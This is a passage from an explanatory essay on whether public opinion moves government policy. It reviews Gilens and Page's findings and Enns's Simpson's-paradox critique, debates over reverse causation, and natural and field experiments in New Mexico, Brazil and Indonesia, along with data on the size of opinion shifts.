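Both corrections make the poor look about as influential as the affluent. The evidence is less clear for people in the middle. In Enns's supplementary results, matching raises their slope from −0.01 to 0.66 but leaves only 166 proposals. With the added intercept, the slope is 0.25, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

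The same method gives strange results for other groups. Mathisen used it in 2024 and found that policy moved against what women wanted, with a slope of −0.22. When Enns added an intercept for proposals that men preferred, the slope for women became +0.38. He also applied Gilens's method to party supporters and found no reliable sign that policy responded to Democrats or independents, but both slopes became clearly positive once he added the intercept. It would be surprising if American governments had ignored the poor, women, Democrats and independents for two decades, so these results are a reason to suspect the method.

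### Three different worlds with the same results

Enns doesn't conclude that policy responds to the poor. He simulated three scenarios, in which the affluent and the poor have equal influence, only the affluent have any, or only the poor do. He then applied the corrected method, with the added intercept, to each.

| True slopes | Estimated slope for the poor | Estimated slope for the affluent |
|---|---|---|
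| 0.164 for each group | 0.32 | 0.31 |
| 0.33 for the affluent, 0 for the poor | 0.31 | 0.33 |
| 0 for the affluent, 0.33 for the poor | 0.33 | 0.29 |

The estimates are nearly identical in all three worlds, and the real estimates, 0.33 and 0.31, are consistent with any of them. Matching cannot distinguish between the three worlds either.

Each equation includes only one group's support. Support among the poor and the affluent correlates at 0.60 even on proposals where the two differ by more than ten points, so the estimate of one group's influence also reflects the influence of the group left out. Gilens's method can miss real influence, and the corrected methods can show influence that a group doesn't have.

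### Whether the affluent still have an advantage

Enns's correction makes the slopes similar, but the intercepts still differ widely. By his estimates, a proposal that half of the poor support has a 45% chance of adoption if the affluent support it more than the poor do, and a 20% chance if they support it less. This difference is larger than the effect of raising support among the poor from 20% to 80%.

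The statistician Andrew Gelman put this objection to Enns in an exchange on his blog, *Is government policy actually “virtually unrelated to the desires”* (2026). He asked whether Gilens's conclusions were so wrong if proposals are more likely to become law when the affluent prefer them. He accepted the point about Simpson's paradox but doubted that it changed the political conclusions much.

Enns answered that a higher intercept would be a different kind of advantage from the one Gilens described, because Gilens's claim that policy doesn't respond to the poor or the middle concerns the slope. Enns also doubts that a higher intercept is an advantage at all. In 1986, for example, 17% of the affluent and 6% of the poor supported cutting Medicare by $700 million. Because the affluent supported the cut more than the poor did, it had a better chance of adoption than 17% support alone would suggest.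 But most affluent people opposed the cut, so this made the outcome they didn't want more likely.

The reverse can happen with popular proposals. In 1995, 81% of the affluent and 94% of the poor wanted government help for students who couldn't afford college. Because support was higher among the poor, the proposal was less likely to become policy than others with equal support among the affluent.

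These examples show that the higher intercept can sometimes hurt the affluent, but not that it does so on balance. A better chance of adoption helps the affluent when most of them want the proposal. They favoured 1,085 of the 1,779 proposals, and probably an even larger share of those on which they were the keener group.

The cause of the difference is harder to establish. Part of it could be the influence of the affluent. If two proposals had the same support among the poor, a government that followed only the affluent would more often adopt the one that the affluent supported more.

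The four imaginary proposals show how hard it is to separate these explanations. Their chances of adoption fit with a government that gives each group a slope of +0.0025 and adds 0.20 whenever the affluent favor a proposal more than the poor do. They fit equally well with a government that adds no bonus but gives the affluent a slope of +0.0075 and the poor a slope of −0.0025. In the simulations, Enns assumes that the bonus is separate from either group's influence, which is the point in dispute.

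But the influence of the affluent can't easily explain the whole difference in the real data. Even when Enns held the affluent's support at 50%, the chance of adoption was 38% if they supported a proposal more than the poor did and 24% if they did not, so a proposal did better when the poor liked it less. Enns told Gelman that it was implausible for politicians to act on the gap between two groups' support, since politicians don't have such detailed data.

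Enns takes a possible explanation from Erikson, who suggested that the proposals poorer people prefer may face more political opposition. That opposition may come from organised interests, the very rich or politicians themselves. If politicians are mostly affluent and act on their own views, ordinary affluent people may be getting coincidental representation too. Similarly, Gelman found that the differences between Republican and Democratic states in America followed the views of richer voters more closely than those of poorer ones. Richer voters' opinions could therefore predict what officials did even if officials weren't responding to them.

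Survey errors could also contribute. If a proposal appears unusually popular with the poor because the question's wording inflated everyone's answers, the affluent support it less than their answers indicate.

Enns thanks Gilens for comments on the article, but neither Gilens nor Page seems to have published a reply.

### What the data say about the very rich

Gilens and Page suspect that much of the influence they attribute to the affluent belongs to multimillionaires and billionaires. Enns thinks the affluent are too ordinary to represent them. A household at the 90th income percentile earned about $155,000 in 2022, which two schoolteachers in Bakersfield, California, could earn together.

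He also compared opinions. In a survey of wealthy people in the Chicago area, whose median wealth was $7.5 million, their answers to 66 policy questions correlated at 0.67 with those of the general public. If the middle correlates at 0.94 with the affluent and 0.67 with the very rich, there is a limit to how closely the affluent and the very rich can agree:

Highest possible correlation = 0.94 × 0.67 + √((1 − 0.94²) × (1 − 0.67²)) ≈ 0.88

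The affluent must therefore resemble the middle more than they resemble the very rich. The calculation combines surveys with different questions, so the limit is approximate. The 13-question comparison that Gilens and Page cite gave a slightly higher figure, 0.91.

This is good evidence that the affluent are a poor stand-in for the very rich, but it doesn't refute Gilens and Page's suspicion. If the opinions of the very rich correlate at, say, 0.85 with those of the affluent and at only 0.67 with those of the middle, the influence of the very rich could still appear in a regression as influence of the affluent. To find out whether this happens, researchers would need to know what very rich people thought of the same proposals.

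### The separate problem with the 2014 model

Simpson's paradox does not explain the 2014 result. Gilens and Page used all 1,779 proposals, not only those with large gaps, and put average citizens and the affluent in the same equation. Enns objects that this model's results depend on how much error the researcher assumes the surveys contain.

Without correction, the slope is −0.93 for average citizens and 1.66 for the affluent. Gilens and Page attributed these implausible figures to shared error, which they estimated from similar questions asked in the same year.

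Enns argues that this estimate is too high, because the answers to such questions can differ for other reasons:

- Different surveys question different people. In Enns's simulations, this kind of chance variation typically accounted for about a fifth of what Gilens had counted as shared error.
- People can change their minds between surveys, and different income groups often do so in the same direction.
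- A change in wording can change the proposal. Support for laws that could put companies out of business for violating privacy was 13 to 16 points lower, depending on income, than support for making such violations a crime. The harsher penalty may simply have been less popular.

To see how much the assumption mattered, Enns varied the amount of shared error in Gilens's earlier model, which includes all three income groups. He tried 3,744 combinations, all with less shared error than Gilens had assumed. In 12% of them, the poor or the middle had a statistically significant positive slope. In another 44%, at least one of those slopes was significantly negative, which Gilens regards as implausible. Enns gave every combination equal weight, though some are surely more realistic than others, so these percentages are not probabilities.

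He also tried correcting the 2014 model for random errors that affect each measure separately, using Gilens's estimates of how reliable the measures are.

| Errors corrected | Average citizens | Affluent | Interest groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared errors, as in 2014 | 0.03 | 0.76 | 0.55 |
| Random errors | 0.98 | −0.18 | 0.55 |
| Both | −10.02 | 11.14 | 0.45 |

Correcting for random errors alone makes average citizens look dominant and the affluent irrelevant. Correcting for both kinds of error, seemingly the most careful approach, gives absurd results. Only the estimate for interest groups is stable, because their positions overlap little with public opinion.

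This suggests that the model can't reliably separate the two groups' influence, but it doesn't show that average citizens have any. If Gilens and Page overestimated the shared error, a smaller correction would tend to move the slope for average citizens back towards −0.93.

Some researchers have tried using the preference gap itself to predict policy. The trouble is that a slope of b on the gap is the same as a slope of +b for the affluent and −b for the poor:

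b × (affluent support − poor support) = b × affluent support − b × poor support

This method forces the two groups' effects to be equal and opposite, so it can't test whether they are. In Gilens's data, it gives +2.70 for the affluent and −2.70 for the poor. Adding either group's support to the equation removes this restriction, but the result is equivalent to the original two-group model.

These problems may also affect the research on Germany, the Netherlands, Norway and Sweden, which used the same two methods. Enns reanalysed only American data, so someone would have to check whether the European data contain the same paradox.

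Studies using other data have found less inequality in representation. Enns cites a study by Brunner, Ross and Washington, who compared California legislators' votes on 77 issues with how people in the state's poorest and richest neighbourhoods had voted on the same proposals. They did not find that people with lower incomes were less well represented. Voting returns avoid survey errors, but each neighbourhood contains people with different incomes. Bhatti and Erikson used two much larger surveys to re-examine Bartels's finding that senators favour high-income constituents, and found no difference between income groups.

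### The public as a whole

Enns suggests using Gilens's data to study the public as a whole, which avoids separating income groups. He put the public's overall support and interest groups' positions into one equation covering all 1,779 proposals. He scaled both from 0 to 1, so each slope compares the lowest value in the data with the highest.

The slope was 2.95 for the public and 2.66 for interest groups, which is too close to say which matters more. With the index of interest groups' positions at its midpoint, the chance of adoption rises from about 12% for the least popular proposal to about 71% for the most popular. When Enns separated business groups from mass-based groups such as unions, the slopes were 3.11 for the public, 2.37 for business groups and 1.11 for mass-based groups.

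This result answers part of Gilens and Page's claim that the link between public opinion and policy is largely spurious. Public opinion remains strongly linked to policy when interest groups are included in the analysis. Public support for a proposal correlates only weakly with the positions of mass-based groups (0.13) and business groups (−0.07), so those groups can't explain the link.

The affluent could still be the only people officials listen to. The whole public's support correlates at 0.95 with theirs, so the slope relating public support to policy would look much the same if that were true. Enns acknowledges that he can't know whether his equation is the true model, and it includes no causes of policy other than public opinion and interest groups.

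## Whether opinion moves policy or something else moves both

Part of the slope that Enns found for the public as a whole could come from something that moves both opinion and policy. The same objection applies to the studies of policy mood and thermostatic feedback.

Suppose a country's defence budget rises a year after the public starts asking for more defence spending. There are several possible explanations:

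| Explanation | What happened | The budget if voters had not changed their minds |
|---|---|---|
| Public influence | Ministers spent more because voters wanted it | No rise |
| Shared reaction to an event | A neighbouring country massed troops, which alarmed both voters and ministers | The same rise |
| Leadership | Ministers decided to spend more and talked voters into it | The same rise |
| Like-minded officials | Ministers think as voters do, and both came to see defence as too weak | The same rise |
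| An elite behind both | Arms companies lobbied ministers and also paid for a press campaign | The same rise, if the lobbying was enough |

Officials who share the public's views are the hardest case to classify. If voters chose ministers for their views on defence, the public has influence, but only at elections. If any likely minister would have held the same views, voters got the policy they wanted by luck.

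### Opinion first, and negative feedback

In the opening essay of the forum that Ryan introduced in April 2026, Wlezien defends the view that policymakers respond to the public. He relies mainly on studies that follow opinion and policy over time, in which opinion changes first. If leaders often settled on a policy and then prepared the public for it, later changes in policy should predict earlier shifts in opinion, and he sees little evidence that they do. He also argues that thermostatic feedback is evidence against the idea that leaders persuade the public, since the public tends to want less of whatever the government has just increased.

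Wlezien doesn't think this settles the matter. He grants that the public and policymakers may be reacting separately to the same things, which researchers can't easily test. He also accepts that politicians try to shape what people want. Nobody was planning to buy an iPhone before Apple offered it, but customers could still decide not to buy one. Similarly, politicians propose things that voters hadn't thought of, and voters decide whether they like them.

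The political theorist Samuel Bagg replied in the same forum that Wlezien's evidence excludes only the crudest kinds of reverse causation. For negative feedback, a little algebra supports him. In the thermostatic model, the relative preference R is the preferred level P* minus actual policy P. Suppose that whenever policy rises by one unit, the preferred level rises by k units, because people get used to the new policy or because leaders persuade them. Then:

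Change in R = (k × change in P) − change in P = (k − 1) × change in P

If k is 0.6 and the government adds $10 billion to the defence budget, the public comes to want $6 billion more than before, but its demand for further increases still falls by $4 billion. Feedback is negative whenever k is less than one, so negative feedback rules out complete persuasion, but leaders may still have persuaded the public to want most of the increase. Researchers can't calculate k from the strength of the feedback, because surveys measure net support in percentage points, not dollars.

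### An elite behind both

Bagg is more concerned about an outside force that moves both opinion and policy. Wealthy people or a narrow interest group might lobby the government while shaping the media stories people get their opinions from. In the following imaginary case, arms companies do both, and the government would have given in to the lobbying whatever voters thought.

| Year | What the companies do | Preferred level | Policy | Demand for more |
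|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| 2 | Start a press campaign and lobby ministers | 120 | 100 | 20 |
| 3 | Win the budget increase | 120 | 120 | 0 |

In this case, opinion moves before policy, and demand for more spending disappears once the budget rises. Both patterns match Wlezien's evidence, even though the public has no influence. The data would look the same if the government had raised the budget to please voters.

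Now suppose that the lobbying alone would have failed, and that ministers acted because the press campaign had won voters over. In that case public opinion did influence the budget, but the companies had shaped that opinion. Bagg thinks this kind of responsiveness has limited democratic value. He argues that people's preferences matter because they express people's own choices or interests, whereas research on social identity suggests that people mostly adopt the views of prominent figures in their own group. He rejects the idea that an elite could know what people want better than they do themselves, but he thinks Wlezien is too quick to equate what people want with what they tell pollsters.

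Scudder and Grillos worry less about preferences that change in response to leaders or policies. They argue that democratic debate is supposed to change minds, as people learn new facts and hear what others need, and that elected officials may lead opinion in a more democratic direction.

Bagg shows that Wlezien's evidence doesn't rule out an elite that moves both opinion and policy, but he doesn't estimate how much of the link between the two such an elite explains. His objection is probably weakest on issues where powerful groups openly disagree, because people hear competing campaigns. It is stronger on the many issues that get little public attention. Bagg notes that researchers typically find policy following changes in opinion on the relatively few issues many voters care about.

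### Voters who follow politicians

In their 2016 book *Democracy for Realists*, Christopher Achen and Larry Bartels argue that most citizens know too little about what officials do to hold them to account, so elections give officials little reason to carry out the public's wishes. They also argue that voters often reward or punish governments for things outside their control. Their best-known example is a series of shark attacks off New Jersey in 1916, which they think lost President Woodrow Wilson votes in beach communities. Anthony Fowler and Andrew Hall later disputed this, finding that shark attacks do not affect presidential elections. Wlezien adds that voters do punish governing parties for extreme policies.

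Achen and Bartels also argue that people choose a party out of group loyalty and then take their policy views from it. This argument poses a more serious problem for studies of responsiveness than their evidence about shark attacks, and doesn't depend on that evidence. In the 2000 presidential campaign, for example, George W. Bush proposed letting people invest some of their Social Security contributions in the stock market, and Al Gore opposed it. The political scientist Gabriel Lenz found that voters who learned the candidates' positions tended to adopt the position of the candidate they already supported. Someone who looked only at surveys from the end of the campaign might have concluded that the issue had decided people's votes.

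Broockman and Butler, in *The Causal Effects of Elite Position-Taking on Voter Attitudes*, tested experimentally whether politicians can change voters' opinions. They worked with state legislators who held contentious positions, such as support for a tax increase. After surveying constituents, they sent each one either a letter in which the legislator took a position the constituent opposed or a control letter that took no such position. They then surveyed the constituents again.

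Their first study covered 395 voters, one legislator and four issues. The second covered 1,057 voters, seven other legislators and 17 issues. Kuipers reports in *The Effect of Politicians’ Positions on Constituent Opinion in the U.S* that the letters made voters significantly more likely to support their legislator's position, which they had opposed. Adding more extensive arguments made no detectable difference, so voters seem to have deferred to the legislator instead of being persuaded by the reasoning. Kuipers also reports little evidence that voters punished legislators for disagreeing with them. The experiment shows how voters respond when they hear from their own legislator and nobody sends them the opposing view. Persuading people is easier under those conditions than during a public dispute.

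Swiss citizens vote in binding referendums on proposals that parliament has already considered in the same wording. Kläy, Eichenberger and colleagues (2026), in *Decision-Makers as Decision-Shapers*, studied 263 federal referendums between 1996 and 2026. They looked for close elections in which the last candidate to win a seat and the first to miss one took opposite sides on a proposal that later went to a referendum. Since a few votes decided these races, districts where the supporter won should otherwise resemble those where the opponent won.

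Electing the supporter raised the district's yes vote by about 8.7 percentage points, enough to turn 46% support into almost 55%. That is surprisingly large for one seat, since the canton of Zürich alone has 36. The estimate applies only to close races between candidates who disagreed. Kläy and colleagues also had to infer the losing candidates' positions from those of their parties, so the effect may partly reflect which party won the seat. The effect was strongest where voters had little other information, which suggests that they take cues from their representatives on complicated proposals.

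Both studies change opinion itself through politicians, so they are good evidence that politicians can move opinion. They don't show how much politicians would change policy if opinion moved for some other reason.

### Officials who already agree with voters

In *When Do Legislators Represent Their Constituents?*, Matsusaka (2025) examines whether legislators vote as their constituents would because they want to keep their seats or because they share their constituents' views. He uses the same votes as in his comparison of responsiveness and congruence, all on state laws that later went to a referendum. He classified the laws and the legislators as conservative or progressive, relying mainly on voting records for the legislators. He then identified votes on which a legislator's ideology conflicted with the view of the district's majority, such as when a conservative represented a district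 that backed same-sex marriage. In these cases, legislators followed their ideology 72% of the time.

Matsusaka found that legislators in competitive districts matched district opinion no more often than those in safe ones. Neither did legislators who could run again, compared with those in their last term, or those whose votes got more media attention. If fear of losing office made legislators follow their constituents, all three groups should have matched district opinion more often. He concludes that voters mostly elect people who share their outlook, and that these legislators then vote according to their own ideology.

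A legislator's voting record may partly reflect what constituents want, but Matsusaka found similar results using legislators' parties instead. Another concern is that the referendums took place after the legislators had voted. If American legislators influence their constituents, as Swiss ones seem to, some of the agreement between legislators and constituents came from that influence.

If Matsusaka is right, the public still has influence, but mainly by replacing legislators. A district that changed its mind halfway through a legislator's term would usually have to wait for an election. This is hard to reconcile with Caughey and Warshaw's conclusion that much of the response to opinion in the states comes from sitting officials. Wlezien points out that legislators can keep their positions while their leaders bring different bills to a vote, which may be part of the explanation. Matsusaka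 also notes that most studies of the question find some evidence that incumbents change their votes when their constituents' opinions change.

### Telling legislators what voters think

Legislators may also vote against their constituents because they misjudge what those constituents want. Scudder and Grillos cite research showing that legislative staff systematically misperceive public opinion, especially when business groups regularly supply them with information.

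*Can Learning Constituency Opinion Affect How Legislators Vote?* (Butler and Nickerson, 2011) describes an experiment in New Mexico that tested whether better information about constituents' opinions would affect legislators' votes. A randomly chosen half of the legislators received survey results from their own districts, and they were much more likely than the others to vote in line with their constituents.

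The informed legislators were selected at random, and both halves of the legislature faced the same economy, governor and news. A shared reaction to events, or an elite influencing both voters and legislators, therefore cannot easily explain why the informed half voted differently. Butler and Nickerson conclude that legislators want to be more responsive than they normally are. The result also suggests that some of the legislators in Matsusaka's data who followed their ideology may not have known that their district disagreed.

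Other legislators have shown less interest. In two field experiments, Kalla and Porter (2020) invited 2,346 American legislators to look at an online dashboard of their constituents' opinions, based on a 2016 survey. Despite extensive outreach, only 11% did so. Those who looked were no better at judging what their constituents thought.

The two sets of results are compatible. The New Mexico legislators received figures on proposals they were about to vote on, whereas Kalla and Porter offered information that legislators had to seek out. Kalla and Porter also measured how accurately legislators perceived opinion, not how they voted.

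These experiments change only what officials know, while opinion stays the same. If a legislator already knows what constituents want and ignores it, more information will make no difference.

### Making more votes count

Brazil changed whose preferences counted in elections when it replaced paper ballots with electronic voting machines. Brazilians used paper ballots until 1994. To choose a state legislator, voters had to write down a candidate's name or five-digit number, and in São Paulo there could be more than a thousand candidates. About 23% of adults couldn't read or write a simple note, and a large share of ballots didn't count because they were blank or contained errors. The new machines had a keypad like a telephone's, showed a photograph of the chosen candidate, and warned voters if they typed a number that matched no candidate.

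In 1998, Brazil didn't have enough electronic voting machines for the whole country, so only municipalities with more than 40,500 registered voters used them. Fujiwara (2015), in *Voting Technology, Political Responsiveness, and Infant Health*, compared municipalities just above and just below this cutoff. In state legislature elections, the machines reduced uncounted votes by more than 10% of turnout, and the reduction was greater where more people were illiterate. The machines also increased left-wing parties' share of the vote.

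Fujiwara then asked whether this affected state spending. He couldn't use the cutoff directly, because each state contains municipalities on both sides of it. Instead, he used the fact that all the remaining municipalities switched to the machines in 2002. Imagine two states that differ in how many of their voters live in municipalities above the cutoff:

| Share of voters above the cutoff | Voters who switched between 1994 and 1998 | Voters who switched between 1998 and 2002 |
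|---|---|---|
| 70% | 70% | 30% |
| 30% | 30% | 70% |

If the machines led to more spending on something poorer voters want, that spending should grow faster in the 70% state after the 1998 election and in the 30% state after the 2002 election. A state's wealth or politics might explain why its spending grew faster throughout, but would not easily explain a reversal after the 2002 election.

Spending on health care followed this pattern. Fujiwara estimates that the machines in effect gave the vote to about a tenth of Brazilian voters and raised health care's share of state budgets by 3.4 percentage points, which increased health spending by 34% over eight years. The share of less educated mothers who had more than seven prenatal visits rose by seven percentage points, and the share of their babies with low birthweight fell by half a point. He found no improvements among more educated mothers,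 who were more likely to use private health care.

A general improvement in the economy or in medicine would probably have helped both groups of mothers. Fujiwara also found no such pattern in general economic conditions or in spending by municipal governments, which had switched to the machines on a different schedule. The electoral authority wanted to count votes more quickly and cheaply, and the machine's chief designer called the fall in uncounted votes "a surprise", so politicians do not seem to have introduced the machines because they already wanted to help the poor.

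This is probably the best evidence here that what voters want affects what governments do. But Fujiwara didn't measure what the newly counted voters wanted. He inferred that they cared more about public health care because poorer Brazilians depend on it. The machines also made more of the existing opinions count without changing anyone's opinion.

### Letting villagers decide

*Direct Democracy and Local Public Goods* (Olken 2010) reports an experiment in 49 Indonesian villages that were applying for money to build things such as roads and irrigation systems. Each village proposed one general project and one project chosen by women. Some villages, selected at random, chose their projects by direct vote. The others held the usual meetings, typically attended by 9 to 15 hamlet representatives and by formal and informal village leaders. According to MIT News, about 80% of villagers took part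 in the direct votes, roughly 20 times the usual number.

Despite the much higher participation, the direct votes had no effect on which types of general project the villages chose. They had more effect on the women's projects, which tended to be in poorer parts of the village. But the types of project women chose were closer to what village elites said they wanted. Olken suggests this is because both groups of villages drew up their lists of possible projects in the same way, and elites had more control over the lists in poorer areas. If so, elites still influenced the options even when poorer women had more say over the final choice.

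The votes made villagers much more satisfied, even with the general projects, whose types hadn't changed. This held when Olken accounted for how well the chosen project matched each person's preferences. Scudder and Grillos cite an experiment in which Americans responded as favourably to being heard by officials as to getting the policies they wanted. People's satisfaction with a government is therefore poor evidence of how much influence they have over it.

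The experiment changes who makes the final decision, not what people want. If the people at the meetings already wanted what most villagers wanted, a direct vote would lead to the same project. Research in other settings fits this explanation: initiatives and referendums seem to bring policy closer to the majority's wishes mainly where politicians and voters want very different things. Economists reported in 2025 that allowing citizens to put measures on the ballot had no significant effect on state finances. A small effect of direct democracy doesn't show that voters lack influence, because representatives may already have been doing what voters wanted.

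### What would follow from a national shift in opinion

Legislators in New Mexico changed their votes when they learned what constituents wanted, and Brazilian states changed their budgets when more poor people's votes counted. These findings make it unlikely that something else always explains the link between opinion and policy, although no experiment has changed what a whole nation wants. If a large part of a nation came to want more of something it cared about, and elections were competitive, policy would probably move in that direction.

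It is much harder to say how far policy would move, because the Brazilian estimate can't simply be applied to a change of opinion. Suppose 100 voters are evenly split over health spending. If ten supporters join the electorate, support rises from 50% to 54.5% (60 out of 110). If ten existing opponents change their minds instead, support rises to 60%. A change of mind moves the balance about twice as far as a new vote because it also removes an opponent. But Brazil's newly counted voters may have had unusually strong unmet needs, in which case politicians had more to gain by responding to them.

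The information experiments have a similar problem. In a national shift, legislators could learn what voters wanted from the news, from polls or from colleagues who had lost their seats, so their low interest in Kalla and Porter's dashboard doesn't mean that they would miss such a shift. But opponents would notice it too. Companies that stood to lose from a new policy might lobby harder, or a party might block it in the other chamber. Or both parties might move towards the new majority, making the response larger than an experiment on individual legislators would suggest.

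Whatever causes a national shift in opinion might also affect policy directly. If a recession makes people want more help for the unemployed, spending on unemployment benefits will rise even if officials ignore public opinion, because more people will qualify. Researchers could learn more by comparing shifts with different causes. If policy follows opinion whether the cause is a recession, a disaster or a new generation of voters, a single hidden cause becomes a less likely explanation.

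## What size and kind of opinion shift the data cover

An estimate of how far policy follows opinion may hold only for opinion shifts like those it was based on. The political scientists Benjamin Page and Robert Shapiro compiled a large record of changes in Americans' opinions on particular policies, using surveys that go back to 1935. Their record gives a good idea of what an ordinary shift looks like.

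### How much opinion changes

Page and Shapiro (1988), in *Democracy, Information, and the Rational Public*, report on 1,128 questions that pollsters had repeated in identical words, so that new wording couldn't explain a new result. They counted a change only if it reached about six percentage points, because a smaller one could easily be sampling error. On 58% of the questions, opinion never changed by that much. The rest produced 556 significant changes, with more than one on some questions.

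| Size of the change | Share of significant changes | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 10 points | 44% | 245 |
| 10 to 19 points | 43% | 239 |
| 20 points or more | 13% | 72 |

The changes of 20 points or more usually took many years. Opinion seldom swung back and forth. Of the 173 questions that pollsters had asked often enough to reveal such swings, only 31 (18%) showed them. A question counted if it had two significant changes in opposite directions within two years, or three changes within four years.

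Page and Shapiro could explain nearly all the changes with gradual developments in society, major events or new information. For example, fewer Americans wanted to spend on the space programme during recessions, and people insisted less on harsh peace terms when a war was going badly. Even abrupt changes in opinion on foreign policy nearly always followed a sudden event.

The data contain few large shifts in opinion, fewer sudden ones, and almost none without a visible cause. This makes the public look sensible, but it also makes sudden shifts the hardest to learn from, because a war or a recession affects officials' decisions whatever voters think, while a slow change in attitudes may have little direct effect on this year's budget.

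### Whether policy moved the same way

*Effects of Public Opinion on Policy* (Page and Shapiro, 1983) compared changes in American opinion between 1935 and 1979 with changes in policy to see whether the two went in the same direction. For instance, if support for spending on space exploration fell, did the government spend less on it?

Page and Shapiro (1983) found considerable agreement between changes in opinion and changes in policy, especially when the change in opinion was large and lasting and the issue was salient. Gilens and Page later summarised this line of research as showing that policy moves in the same direction as opinion about two thirds of the time. If policy always moved and its direction were random, the figure would be half.

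Page and Shapiro concluded that opinion is often a proximate cause of policy, and that it affects policy more than policy affects it. A proximate cause is only the most immediate one, so this leaves open what changed opinion. They also warned against concluding that American government is responsive in general.

A match in direction between opinion and policy doesn't show how strongly the government responded. If the public comes to want income tax cut by 20% and Congress cuts it by 1%, that counts as a match, just as a 20% cut would.

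It is tempting to infer that governments respond more strongly to large shifts than to small ones. They may, since a politician is more likely to notice a 25-point change than a 7-point one. But there are two other possible explanations:

- Some of the smallest changes are probably sampling error despite the six-point threshold. Policy can't follow a change that didn't happen, so small measured changes would match policy less often even if the government responded equally to every real one.
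- Large changes usually took longer, which gave the government more time to act. Over twenty years, several elections can replace officials who disagree with the public, and new generations can move both voters and legislators in the same direction.

The second explanation matters most for sudden shifts. If policy matched large changes in opinion because those changes were slow, a 25-point change within one year might at first affect policy much less than a similar change over two decades.

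Shifts in opinion are also hard to date. Suppose pollsters ask about a law in 1950 and again in 1960, support rises by 15 points between the two surveys, and Congress passes the law in 1955. Opinion may have changed before the law or after it. More frequent surveys would show which came first, but pollsters don't ask most questions every year.

### How much opinion varies in other data

Other kinds of data cover different ranges. The units differ too, so the figures below are only roughly comparable.

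| Data | What researchers compare | How much opinion varies |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated questions | The same question at two dates | Most significant changes are under 20 points |
| Support for equal rights | The same public over three to six decades | 0.35 to 0.68 points a year, or about 15 to 22 points in all |
| Net support for health spending | The same public from 1976 to 1999 | Average of +57, never below +47 |
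| Gilens's proposals | Different proposals | Comparisons often run from 20% to 80% support |

Changes in net support exaggerate how many people have changed their minds. If 5% of respondents switch from "too much" to "too little", net support rises by ten points.

Policy mood moves slowly, and because it combines many issues, a shift on any one of them has less effect on it. If an index gave equal weight to 20 questions, a 20-point jump on one of them would move it by about one point. So Erikson's estimate that each point of mood leads to about three major laws applies to a public that has moved on many issues together. It doesn't show what Congress would do if people changed their minds only about, say, nuclear power.

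The surveys on health spending have another kind of gap, because they include no year in which most Americans wanted to spend less. Net support for more spending stayed far above zero throughout the period, so researchers can only compare years of strong demand with years of very strong demand.

### Two proposals are not one proposal at two times

Gilens compared unpopular proposals with popular ones, so his data include much larger differences in opinion, such as the gap between 20% and 80% support. These are differences between proposals, and no group's support for any one proposal changed by 60 points.

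An ordinary change of opinion is much smaller. If Gilens's equation for the proposals that most divided rich and poor applied to a single proposal, a rise in support from 45% to 55% among the affluent would raise the proposal's chance of adoption only from about 30% to 34%. The equation may not apply, because popular and unpopular proposals also differ in other ways.

Suppose a proposal to raise the petrol tax has 30% support and a 0.20 chance of adoption, and a proposal to give veterans better medical care has 70% support and a 0.50 chance. The second proposal has 40 points more support and a 0.30 higher chance of adoption.

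Suppose support for the petrol tax rises to 70%, but it is still a tax, and oil companies and haulage firms still oppose it. If each point of support adds 0.0025 to its chance of adoption, that chance rises to 0.30, compared with 0.50 for the veterans' proposal. The remaining 0.20 of the original difference came from things that made the veterans' proposal easier to pass.

In symbols:

Chance of adopting a proposal = a + b × Support

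Each proposal has its own a, which covers everything that helps or hinders it apart from its popularity. b is the effect that a change in opinion has on a single proposal. Comparing proposals gives b only if a is unrelated to support. In the example, a is 0.125 for the petrol tax and 0.325 for veterans' care, so the comparison gives a slope of 0.0075, three times the true value of b.

The data can also understate the effect of public support. When a popular proposal faces little opposition, the government may adopt it quickly, and pollsters then have no reason to keep asking about it. The popular proposals that stay in the surveys would be the ones with stubborn opponents, which succeed less often.

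Page and Shapiro followed the same proposals over time, so whatever stayed constant about a proposal, such as its basic cost or its natural opponents, cannot explain a change in policy. But the opinion shifts they measured are much smaller than the differences in opinion between proposals in Gilens's data. Researchers must therefore choose between a wide range of opinion across different proposals and a narrow range on the same one.

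### Majorities that want change

The effect of a shift also depends on whether people want a policy changed or left alone. Gilens and Page found that changes favoured by a narrow majority of the American public happened only about 30% of the time, rising to about 43% when 80% of the public was in favour.

Gilens and Page attribute this to status quo bias, a political system's tendency to leave policy unchanged even when a majority wants change. A bill has to pass both the House and the Senate, the president can veto it, and congressional rules give minorities further ways to block it. Majorities that oppose a change usually get their way because any one of these obstacles may be enough to stop it.

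This doesn't mean that opponents of change have more influence, since most proposals fail anyway. Comparing narrow and very large majorities is more informative. It suggests that more support helps, but that a proposal backed by four fifths of the public is still more likely to fail than to pass.

Other groups face the same inertia. When the affluent and organised interest groups both strongly favoured a proposal, the government adopted it only about 56% of the time. The proposals that failed despite this support included tax cuts and more money for schools.

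Status quo bias makes it risky to describe the effect of opinion with a single slope. Suppose support for a new programme rises from 40% to 60%. To satisfy the majority, the government has to write a law, find the money and overcome opposition. If support falls from 60% to 40% instead, the government can satisfy the majority by doing nothing. An estimate that averages over rises and falls could therefore overstate the effect of the first shift and understate the effect of the second.

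Evidence from the American states also suggests that 50% support is not a reliable tipping point. Lax and Phillips found that state policy is highly responsive to opinion but matches the majority only half the time. Both can be true if each policy has its own tipping point. For instance, states might rarely adopt one policy until 65% of their citizens want it, but adopt another with only 35% support. Gaining a majority would then do little for the first policy's chances, while moving from 60% to 70% support would raise them a lot.

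Lax and Phillips found that policy was more likely to match the majority on salient issues, but salience doesn't guarantee a match. In *Popular Control of Public Policy*, Matsusaka examined ten high-profile issues across the 50 states and found that states chose the majority's policy 59% of the time, only nine percentage points more than random choice would.

Comparisons like these use the policies that states have in place, some of which may be decades old. *Democratic Deficit on Salient Issues*, a 2018 study of immigration and health care, accounted for past policy to see whether states moved towards what their citizens wanted. States were more likely to do so when the majority was lopsided. This method comes closer to measuring the effect of an opinion shift than comparing existing laws does, and the result again suggests that a bare majority often isn't enough.

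### One year, four years or decades

Researchers also choose how long to wait for policy to respond. Studies of thermostatic feedback usually relate opinion to the next year's budget. Gilens allowed four years for a proposal to become policy, though most that did so took no more than two. Erikson compared public mood in one presidential term with laws in the next, and Caughey and Warshaw followed the states for almost eight decades.

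The choice of time window can greatly affect the result. In the earlier model of gradual change in the states, a lasting one-unit shift in opinion eventually moves policy by 0.8 units, but less than a fifth of that change would appear in a four-year window.

| Years after the shift | Movement in policy | Share of the eventual movement |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.04 | 5% |
| 4 | 0.15 | 19% |
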